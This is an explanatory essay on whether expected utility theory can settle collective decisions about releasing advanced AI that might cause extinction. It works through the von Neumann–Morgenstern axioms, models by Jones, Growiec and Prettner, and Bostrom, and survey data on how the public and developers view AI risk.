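# Can expected utility guide collective decisions about AI risk when attitudes to risk differ?

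## Expected utility, attitudes to risk and choosing for a group

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a person should choose when the outcomes are uncertain. A person who follows it gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the largest total. The theory concerns a single chooser with one set of beliefs and one attitude to risk, but decisions about advanced AI bind everyone, including people who would accept very different amounts of danger for the same benefit.

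Suppose a company has finished a new AI system that would probably speed up medicine and make most people much richer, but might escape human control and kill everyone. The company or a government decides whether to release it, and nobody can opt out of the result. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver, however, asks the passengers first. Some people in the industry think the danger from AI is far above 1%. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports one such estimate for the next decade from a researcher at a leading AI company.

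*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In its simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because new medicine would hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* up to about 97%. This calculation gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first, and someone can refuse a 90% chance of death on those terms without making an arithmetic mistake. Bostrom's later models give extra years less weight.

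A person's risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept for a particular benefit. Häggström warns against applying a cutoff to each product separately. If the cutoff were 2% for each new AI model, and each release actually carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

### The axioms and what they deliver

A lottery, in this theory, is any option that assigns probabilities to outcomes. Releasing the system is a lottery over flourishing and extinction. Not releasing it is also a lottery, a dull one that gives the status quo for certain (a simplification, since the status quo has dangers of its own). If outcome *x*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ and utility *u*(*x*ᵢ), the expected utility of lottery *L* is

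$$EU(L)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to rank lotteries by this average rather than by the worst case or the most likely case. Their argument starts from a person's preferences between lotteries, instead of from numbers, and puts four conditions on those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual arguments over each condition.

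- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not an allowed answer, which is demanding when the outcomes are as unlike as curing ageing and ending the species. Most decision theorists settle for something weaker, that a person could fill any gaps without breaking the other conditions.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The standard defence is the "money pump". Someone whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little to trade around it, and ends up with the original option and less money.
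- Continuity: if A is the worst of three outcomes, C the best and B in between, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that every chance of it, however tiny, rules an option out. Many people say that no chance of death is worth ten dollars. The usual reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. Häggström makes a similar concession about extinction, and would not object to a release that carried a chance of 10⁻³⁰.
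- Independence: if a person likes B at least as much as A, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome should not reverse the ranking. What two options have in common should drop out of the comparison. The economist Maurice Allais found a famous exception. Many people take a certain 2,400 dollars over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Change the shared 66% chance of 2,400 into a 66% chance of nothing, in both options, and many of the same people switch to the gamble.

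Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the person does. (This is a representation theorem. The person needn't ever do the sum.) The function comes out of the person's choices, and the release decision shows how. Give extinction a utility of 0 and the good outcome a utility of 1. Then look for the mix of the two that the person finds exactly as good as leaving things alone. If that mix is a 75% chance of the good outcome and a 25% chance of extinction, the status quo has a utility of 0.75, and the person's risk cutoff is 25%. On any scale, the cutoff is

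$$p^*=\frac{u(\text{good outcome})-u(\text{status quo})}{u(\text{good outcome})-u(\text{extinction})}$$

The 0 and 1 were arbitrary choices, because the theorem fixes the utility function except for its zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zeros and units. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same person's status quo is at 4, and the cutoff is still 25%. The cutoff stays the same because its formula uses only ratios of differences in utility, which don't change with the scale.

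The freedom to choose a scale is harmless for one person but matters when we add up the utilities of two. Suppose Ana's cutoff is 30% and Ben's is 2%, so on the 0-to-1 scale the status quo has a utility of 0.70 for Ana and 0.98 for Ben. A release with a 10% chance of extinction has an expected utility of 0.90 for each of them. Ana gains 0.20 and Ben loses 0.08, so the total favours release. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, he makes exactly the same choices, and nothing in the theorem favours the old scale over the new one. But his loss is now 0.80, so the total goes against release. Saying that Ana's gain is larger or smaller than Ben's loss requires an interpersonal comparison, and the axioms provide no basis for one.

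The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel, but nobody has odds of that kind for an AI catastrophe. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption with a richer set of axioms, which derive both a utility function and a probability function from a person's preferences. These probabilities are subjective, so two people who satisfy every axiom can assign very different probabilities to the same event.

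### Risk aversion as a bend in the curve

A coin toss for 1,000 dollars or nothing pays 500 dollars on average. A person who strictly prefers a certain 500 dollars to the toss is risk averse about money. Expected utility theory has one way to represent this preference: the step from 0 to 500 dollars adds more utility than the step from 500 to 1,000. On a graph of utility against money, the curve gets flatter as money rises.

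The bend in the curve doesn't have to mean that the second 500 dollars pleases the person less than the first. Mongin and Pivato use the same sums of money to explain why in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. The utilities were derived from choices between gambles, so they describe the person's preferences between gambles. If every lottery's expected utility is positive, cubing these values keeps the lotteries in the same order but changes the gaps between them, and the new numbers no longer have the expected-utility form. Somebody could enjoy the second 500 as much as the first and simply hate coin tosses. Treating the curve as a measure of welfare takes a further assumption, which may be reasonable but needs its own defence.

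Economists usually work with one family of curves, called constant relative risk aversion. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic model of how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth, writes it as

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq 1),\qquad u(c)=\bar u+\log c\quad(\gamma=1)$$

Here *c* is consumption, roughly what a person has to live on, and γ is the risk aversion coefficient. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses value. "Relative" means that a person's attitude to gambling a given share of their consumption stays the same however rich they are. For example, a coin toss between living on $20,000 and $60,000 a year gives an average of $40,000.

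| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Certain income as good as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 40,000 |
| 1 | one half | about 34,600 |
| 2 | one quarter | 30,000 |
| 3 | one eighth | about 26,800 |

Over ordinary incomes, then, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 3 changes the answer by less than a quarter. The curves diverge when the potential gain is enormous, because utility rises slowly but without limit at γ = 1, whereas for γ above 1 it never exceeds the constant ū, however large consumption becomes.

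Jones gives death a utility of zero and adds the constant ū only to the utility of being alive, so ū helps determine how much better life today is than death. The constant cancels out in a gamble over income but not in a gamble with extinction. Therefore, γ alone does not determine anyone's risk cutoff.

### Four reasons to oppose the same release

Strictly, risk attitude is how a person weighs a safer prospect against a riskier one with a higher average payoff, with their beliefs held fixed. In arguments about AI, people use the phrase much more broadly. For example, four people might all oppose releasing the system for different reasons.

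One of them thinks the system has a 30% chance of killing everyone and would happily approve it at 1%. This objection rests on a probability estimate, so evidence about the system's safety could change the verdict.

Another accepts the official odds but doubts the benefits. These arguments depend heavily on the value placed on outcomes. If success would extend the 40 remaining years Bostrom assumes to 60 instead of 1,400, the same formula gives a cutoff of 33% instead of 97%, even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

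A third opponent expects the riches to arrive but thinks they would add little to an already comfortable life. This opponent's utility function is strongly curved, with a high γ. A safety test would help here only if it brought the danger below a much lower cutoff.

The last opponent agrees with a supporter of the release about the odds and the utility of every outcome, but still opposes the release because they dislike such a wide spread of possible outcomes.

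People do mix these up. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, recalls writing that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took the 2% as his estimate of the danger. (He then gave an actual estimate, for the AI race playing a central part in human extinction, and it was also around 2%, which can't have helped.)

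The curvature of a utility function is hard to tell apart from an aversion to spread in utility itself. Expected utility theory allows any degree of risk aversion about money or years of life, through curvature, but none about utility. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1, and another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. If the payoffs are in units of utility, both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them, though nearly everyone would feel the difference.

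Their other example is a pair of diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a dull one and both give themselves a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, but Kate books the dull one. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that values and beliefs don't settle what a person will do. A strict follower of von Neumann and Morgenstern would answer that Kate's booking reveals that she values the fashionable restaurant no more than twice as highly as the dull one, counting no dinner as zero. Whether that answer is right depends on whether utility is a real quantity, like strength of desire, that one could learn about apart from choices between gambles, and philosophers still disagree about that. Those who defend Kate's choice have built alternatives, such as risk-weighted expected utility, that relax the independence axiom.

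### From one person to a society

Each axiom requires preferences to be coherent, and a person like Kate already has preferences to which it can apply. If hers run in a circle, she can notice, and she has a reason to fix them because she is the one who loses money by acting on them. A society has no preferences until somebody constructs them from those of its members, and the axioms don't specify how to do that.

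Society still has to choose whether to release the system, and a government that keeps reversing itself wastes money, just as an inconsistent person does. That is a fair reason to want coherent public policy, but accepting any danger below 30% and accepting none above 2% are both coherent policies. Ana's and Ben's rankings each satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, so society must still decide whose ranking to use, or what mixture of the two.

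An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns individual preferences, utilities or beliefs into a collective ranking. Majority voting and adding up utilities are examples. The least controversial condition on such rules is the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin and Pivato state it in two parts. If everyone is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent. If at least one person prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. The principle is easy to accept partly because it leaves many options unranked. For example, it does not rank release against no release, because Ana wants the release and Ben doesn't.

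Requiring everyone's consent would not solve this problem. As Häggström notes, giving each of eight billion people a veto would effectively ban any project that affects them all, and any weaker rule would expose some people to a danger they refused.

Unanimity can be assessed ex ante or ex post. An ex ante judgement compares people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves. If each person has, say, a 95% chance of a long life and a 5% chance of death, the ex ante question is whether that prospect is better for them than the status quo. An ex post judgement first evaluates each possible outcome as a state of society, such as a world where everyone flourishes or one where everyone is dead, and then weights those evaluations by the outcomes' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that a society can adopt both standards when all its members share the same probabilities, but that the two conflict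 when members' probabilities differ.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule that uses only individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and society respects the Pareto principle, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's conditions do not determine the weights, which is the same problem as with Ben's scale.

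Economic models of AI risk often skip the construction. Jones models a single planner who maximises expected utility for a population whose members all have the same risk aversion, γ, and population size then cancels out of the decision. He adds that people with different values of γ "will feel very differently about using A.I.", but a planner acting for them would still need to use some value of γ. Mongin and Pivato credit the economist Prasanta Pattanaik with the general point that imposing the axioms on an impartial observer already gives that observer an attitude to risk, and that a different observer could just as reasonably have another.

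## How risk aversion changes the acceptable chance of extinction

The planner's risk aversion, γ, can move the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in fifty. Jones showed this with two small models in a 2023 working paper, published in 2024 as the journal article *The AI Dilemma*. He wanted to see which inputs matter most, not to find the right answer, since nobody knows several of the inputs.

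### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e*^(−δ*T*). To keep the algebra simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so *T* is really a measure of how heavily society uses AI. If people survive, they consume *c* every year from then on. The planner chooses *T* to maximise

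$$EU(T)=e^{-\delta T}\,\frac{N}{\rho}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

where *N* is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which the planner gives less weight to utility further in the future. Both only multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of *T*.

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ*u*(*c*), the chance of extinction times the utility of being alive. It gains *gcu*′(*c*), the extra consumption times *u*′(*c*), the utility of one more dollar. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger, and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives

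$$v(c)\equiv\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side, *v*(*c*), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live at about $10 million, or about $250,000 per year. Dividing this by average annual consumption of about $40,000 gives a *v* of roughly 6 today. If γ is 1 or more, *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from another dollar.

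If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *g*/δ is 10, and the planner should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. (Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up".) How much consumption must grow first depends on γ. If today's consumption is set to 1, *v* is 6 + log *c* at γ = 1, so log *c* must reach 4, which takes a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher.

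| γ | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, *g*/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, *v*, starts at 6, which is already higher, so all three planners stop immediately. The coefficient γ affects how quickly *v* rises but not its starting value, so it doesn't affect the decision to begin. With 10% growth, all three begin if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, and none begins if it is higher. Evidence about the risk could therefore settle whether to begin, even among people who disagree about when to stop because their values of γ differ.

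Making the technology safer can increase the total risk of extinction, because the planner may run the AI for longer. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, a planner with risk aversion γ = 1 runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. With γ = 2, the total risk rises only from about 4% to about 5%.

Jones's remark that people will feel very differently about AI applies to differences in income as well as in γ, and his formulas show that income can have a large effect. Suppose everyone has γ = 2 and AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, again with a 1% yearly risk. Someone living on $20,000 has a *v* of 2.5 and would run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone living on $80,000 has a *v* of 13 and would not start it. The two have the same beliefs and utility function, but the poorer person has more to gain.

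### A single gamble

Releasing a system that may escape control is more like one throw of the dice than a yearly hazard. In his other model, Jones puts the whole risk at the moment of adoption. Either everyone dies at once, or consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Death again has a utility of zero, so adopting AI is worthwhile as long as (1 − δ) × *U*(AI) is larger than *U*(no AI), where *U* is the discounted total of all future utility. The highest acceptable risk is

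$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U(\text{no AI})}{U(\text{AI})}$$

which is the risk cutoff of a single person, applied to a planner.

When γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, which stays below 7 however much people consume. Jones's effective discount rate is 2% a year, half for mortality and half for impatience (net of births). At that rate, 7 units a year forever are worth 7/0.02, or 350. From this we subtract the discounted total of 1/*c*, which shrinks as people get richer. It comes to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, with AI. That leaves 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

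Jones repeats the calculation for AI that also halves mortality, and for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite overnight.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the infinite-consumption column, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% at γ = 2, because an average American already gets 6 of the 7 units of value that wealth could ever provide. Ordinary growth at 2% would supply half of the missing seventh, after discounting for the years it takes, which leaves half of a seventh, or 7.1%. At γ = 3, a thirteenth is missing and ordinary growth supplies two-thirds of it, which leaves 2.6%.

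At γ = 1 or below, where utility has no ceiling, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on γ above 1. Disliking the conclusion is a respectable reason to doubt logarithmic utility, but it doesn't measure anyone's attitude to risk. We also can't learn much from choices over ordinary incomes about the utility curve at 55 times today's consumption, where the disagreement lies.

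### Longer lives instead of more money

Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the γ = 2 cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling limits how good a year can be, but not how many years a person lives. In the hand calculation, lower mortality raises the value of the 7 units a year from 350 to 7/0.015, or 467. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

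The planners' cutoffs are also closer together when AI lengthens lives. If AI only speeds up growth, the cutoff at γ = 1.01 is about 18 times the cutoff at γ = 3. If it also halves mortality, the ratio is about 2. People with very different attitudes to risk may therefore agree on whether to accept the extinction risk from AI that halves mortality, even if they disagree when it only speeds up growth.

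Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable chance of extinction. Jones lowers the part of the discount rate that reflects impatience and births from 1% to −0.45%, and assumes infinite consumption. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because the extra years of life are hardly discounted.

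Some of that jump comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. He also gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births, fixed lifespans and no discounting. Doubling the lifespan then eventually doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility accepts a risk of up to 50%. The high acceptable risk therefore depends on counting the welfare of people who would not otherwise be alive at the time, but not on a population that grows forever.

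The 4.9% and 29% figures apply to a choice between adopting AI now and doing without it. Jones leaves out the options of spending on safety and waiting for the risk to fall. His planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, a judgment many people would dispute.

### Why another model gives far lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately. If they don't, consumption grows at the pace at which computers and robots accumulate, instead of 1.75% a year. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after the takeover, their planner tolerates an immediate extinction risk of about 45% at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and 0.001% at γ = 2. (The text of the paper prints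 the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028.)

Other assumptions matter much less once γ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner try discount rates from 0.2% to 5% and growth rates from 5% to 40%, and the cutoff at γ = 1.5 never rises much above 0.3%. They also calculate how long the planner would want humanity to last if AI brought 30% growth followed by certain extinction. At the same 3% discount rate, that is about 42 years at γ = 1, 196 years at γ = 1.5 and 379 years at γ = 2.

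But why does γ = 2 give 0.001% here and 4.9% in Jones's model? Faster growth and a different discount rate can't explain a gap of several thousandfold. The main cause is the value of life. Jones adjusts the constant ū for every γ so that a year of life is always worth 6 years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner use a utility function that is zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and they keep that minimum fixed as γ changes:

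$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *C* is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum. The published cutoffs fit a present-day *C* of about 47,000. At that level, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. With γ = 2, a year of life is therefore worth nearly two billion dollars to someone who lives on $40,000 a year.

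Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much, so the 0.001% is a poor guide to what a very risk-averse person would accept. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 0.5% at γ = 2. Jones's cutoffs are easier to defend because he fixes the value of life from evidence before changing γ. In both papers, though, cutoffs are high when utility has no ceiling and fall steeply once it has one.

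Growiec and Prettner add two warnings that apply to both papers. In these models γ also determines how much a person wants to even out consumption over time, and nobody knows whether the people who want this most are also the ones who fear extinction. They also expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk. Humanity could then act as if its γ were well below that of the average person.

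### Counting only years of life

The 97% cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model is 1 − 40/1,400, which is the formula behind Jones's cutoffs with years of life in place of utility. Because the whole benefit consists of extra years, a ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't lower the cutoff. Bostrom also allows life after superintelligence to be better, not just longer. If it were twice as good, each of the 1,400 years would count double, and the cutoff would be 98.6%.

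The 97% cutoff depends heavily on giving a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. At Bostrom's standard discount rate of 3%, an average of 40 remaining years is worth 18 undiscounted years, and an average of 1,400 is worth only 33. The cutoff for the same now-or-never choice then falls to 44%, or to 72% if life afterwards is twice as good.

Bostrom then assumes that each additional year of life adds less utility than the one before. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. He models this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, near the middle of the estimates from health economics. Doubling that total then multiplies utility by only 1.67, so a person refuses the coin flip. The cutoff for an acceptable chance of extinction drops from 72% to 61%, a much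 smaller change than discounting makes.

(Bostrom also uses the letter γ and calls this a risk aversion of 0.26. It measures aversion to gambles over years of life, so we can't compare it with a γ of 1 or 2 over consumption.)

A power of 0.74 puts no upper limit on the value of a longer life. Bostrom discusses a view that sets something like a limit, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy adds little. He grants that this would favour waiting significantly longer, but he rejects the view because the illness and loneliness that old age now brings would not apply to people restored to youthful health. That is a fair explanation of why more years might appeal to us, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year would be worth nearly as much as the fiftieth.

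### Waiting for a lower risk

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, and there the 97% is no longer the relevant number. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die of other causes before the launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Without discounting, expected years of life are highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

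$$p=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *p* is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best launch date is a little over nine years away. So a person who would accept a 97% risk rather than never launch should still refuse a 50% risk today if waiting would reduce it.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes fastest just after a powerful system is built, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore tends to favour developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

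The best date also depends on who is choosing. Under the same formula and rate of safety progress, someone expected to live another 10 years would launch at a 48% risk, whereas someone expected to live another 60 would wait until the risk had fallen to 13%. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off would make the best date earlier. These interests would conflict even if everybody had the same utility function.

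### What the life-expectancy calculation omits

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people alive now. It can include a parent's concern for a living child but not concern for generations not yet born. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the interests of future people to other work. In reply to critics, he has said that he would not defend the restricted view as correct all things considered, though it might be part of a better view. He has also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

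That last reply may be right about governments, but there are many positions between the two. A person can care much less about the future than about the living and still think the end of humanity is far worse than everyone dying at the usual age. Giving that loss even modest weight would lower the cutoff.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being rather than what they want. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000, but this is a guess that a survey could test. Bostrom does consider what people want for each other. An old person might favour a delay for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might favour haste for the old person's sake, and Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. This argument works only for affection between people who are alive at the same time.

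Häggström's remaining objection is that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom has answered that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it, just as it can for a surgical patient, who also makes the final decision. The paper says that its results don't imply any particular policy. Häggström regards the paper's restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" for reckless advice.

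Bostrom can fairly publish a calculation without recommending that anyone act on it. But the comparison with surgery is harder to defend, because a patient accepts a risk only to themselves, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had considered the same odds and refused.

### Three groups and one release

To illustrate this conflict, suppose developers, regulators and the public each have a different value of γ in Jones's single-gamble model, with 10% growth and no change in mortality. Their risk cutoffs are then 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%, respectively. These values of γ are hypothetical, so the example doesn't show that real developers accept more risk than real regulators.

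Suppose all three groups agree that a release has a 3% chance of causing extinction. The table gives each group's expected utility from the release on a scale where extinction is 0 and the status quo is 100.

| Group | γ | Risk cutoff | Expected utility of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1.01 | 35% | 149 | yes |
| Regulators | 2 | 4.9% | 102 | yes |
| Public | 3 | 1.9% | 99 | no |

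As with Ana and Ben, each group has its own scale, so the scores can't be compared across groups.

Two groups accept the release and the public rejects it, but none of them reasons badly. They all use the same probability, expect the same growth and maximise expected utility correctly. All three would accept the release if the risk fell below 1.9%. They would also accept a 3% risk if they expected AI to halve mortality, since even the public's cutoff would then be 26.5%.

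## What is known about how developers, regulators and the public differ

In the three-group example, the public is the most cautious. Surveys do show that the public is cautious, but nobody appears to have used a gamble about AI to measure γ for developers, regulators or the public.

### A 1% risk for 20 more years of life

In 2025, University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians for the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). About half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, as Noetel reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

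A high γ doesn't explain this refusal. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 years justifies an extinction risk of 8% to 10% whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, even without counting any benefit to the climate. People who refuse a 1% risk must have other reasons. They may doubt the promised benefits, care about generations not yet born, or object to gambling with other people's lives. Noetel's article doesn't define "catastrophic". If respondents pictured a disaster that would kill only some of humanity, their refusal is even further from what the model predicts.

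In SARA, 80% of respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Bostrom's simplest model instead favours launching today. An average person can expect about 1,330 years of life from a launch today at a 5% risk, but only about 1,090 from a launch in ten years at 0.5%, because more than a fifth of people would die in the meantime. Most respondents probably weren't imagining lives of 1,400 years. But a majority also supported delays of 50 years, and most adults would not live long enough to enjoy the benefits. This suggests that, as Häggström suspected, many respondents were not thinking only of their own survival.

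Another result is that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Noetel puts the danger experts forecast from AI at 4,000 times that of flying, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so this comes to roughly 600,000 deaths a year. But this figure averages a small chance of an enormous disaster with a large chance of none, and people needn't consider it equivalent to losing that many lives every year. The aviation result also doesn't measure what people would give up for that level of safety.

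These questions are hypothetical, and respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay. Someone with a disease that AI might cure next year could answer differently from someone asked about "advanced AI" in general. The answers are better evidence that many people reject this kind of trade than they are of the exact risk cutoff, such as whether it is 0.9% or 3%. Observing what people do would not help much either. Millions of people use chatbots, but this doesn't show that they accept the danger to everyone, because one person's use hardly changes it.

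### American polls

Polls in the United States also find the public cautious, but most ask about the pace of AI rather than how much risk is acceptable. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) held this view.

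When the same September poll asked about government priorities, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while about half said so of innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that made voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

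None of these answers shows the highest risk a person would accept. Someone who says "too fast" may expect a disaster, or may just expect to lose their job.

In a more detailed poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and asked about the benefits and dangers of AI separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, hosts the results. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. About two-thirds called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

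Only 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The models that produce high risk cutoffs rely on the benefit of longer lives, so people who don't want that benefit will have lower cutoffs at any γ. Curing diseases was much more popular, at 83%, but that question was about AI at the level of human experts.

### Developers who see a large risk and keep building

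In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade and that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Other important staff endorsed the warning but stayed at Anthropic, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

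Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when talking to the press, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. If so, published estimates could be lower than private ones. But people who say nothing in public may be less worried than those who speak up.

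A safety researcher is also a poor example of someone accepting a gamble, because a researcher such as Hubinger may believe that the company would build the system anyway and that safety work makes it less dangerous. Coxon and Hubinger could have the same γ and similar fears but disagree about whether staying at the company helps.

Bryson Gillette's poll comes closest to comparing developers with the public directly. Among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in any other group the pollsters list. An even larger share of these workers supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Support for unrestricted development was also fairly high, at 39%, among people who scored lowest on a quiz about AI's abilities. The poll sampled 2,000 ordinary adults, so it can't have included many people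 who build frontier systems.

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

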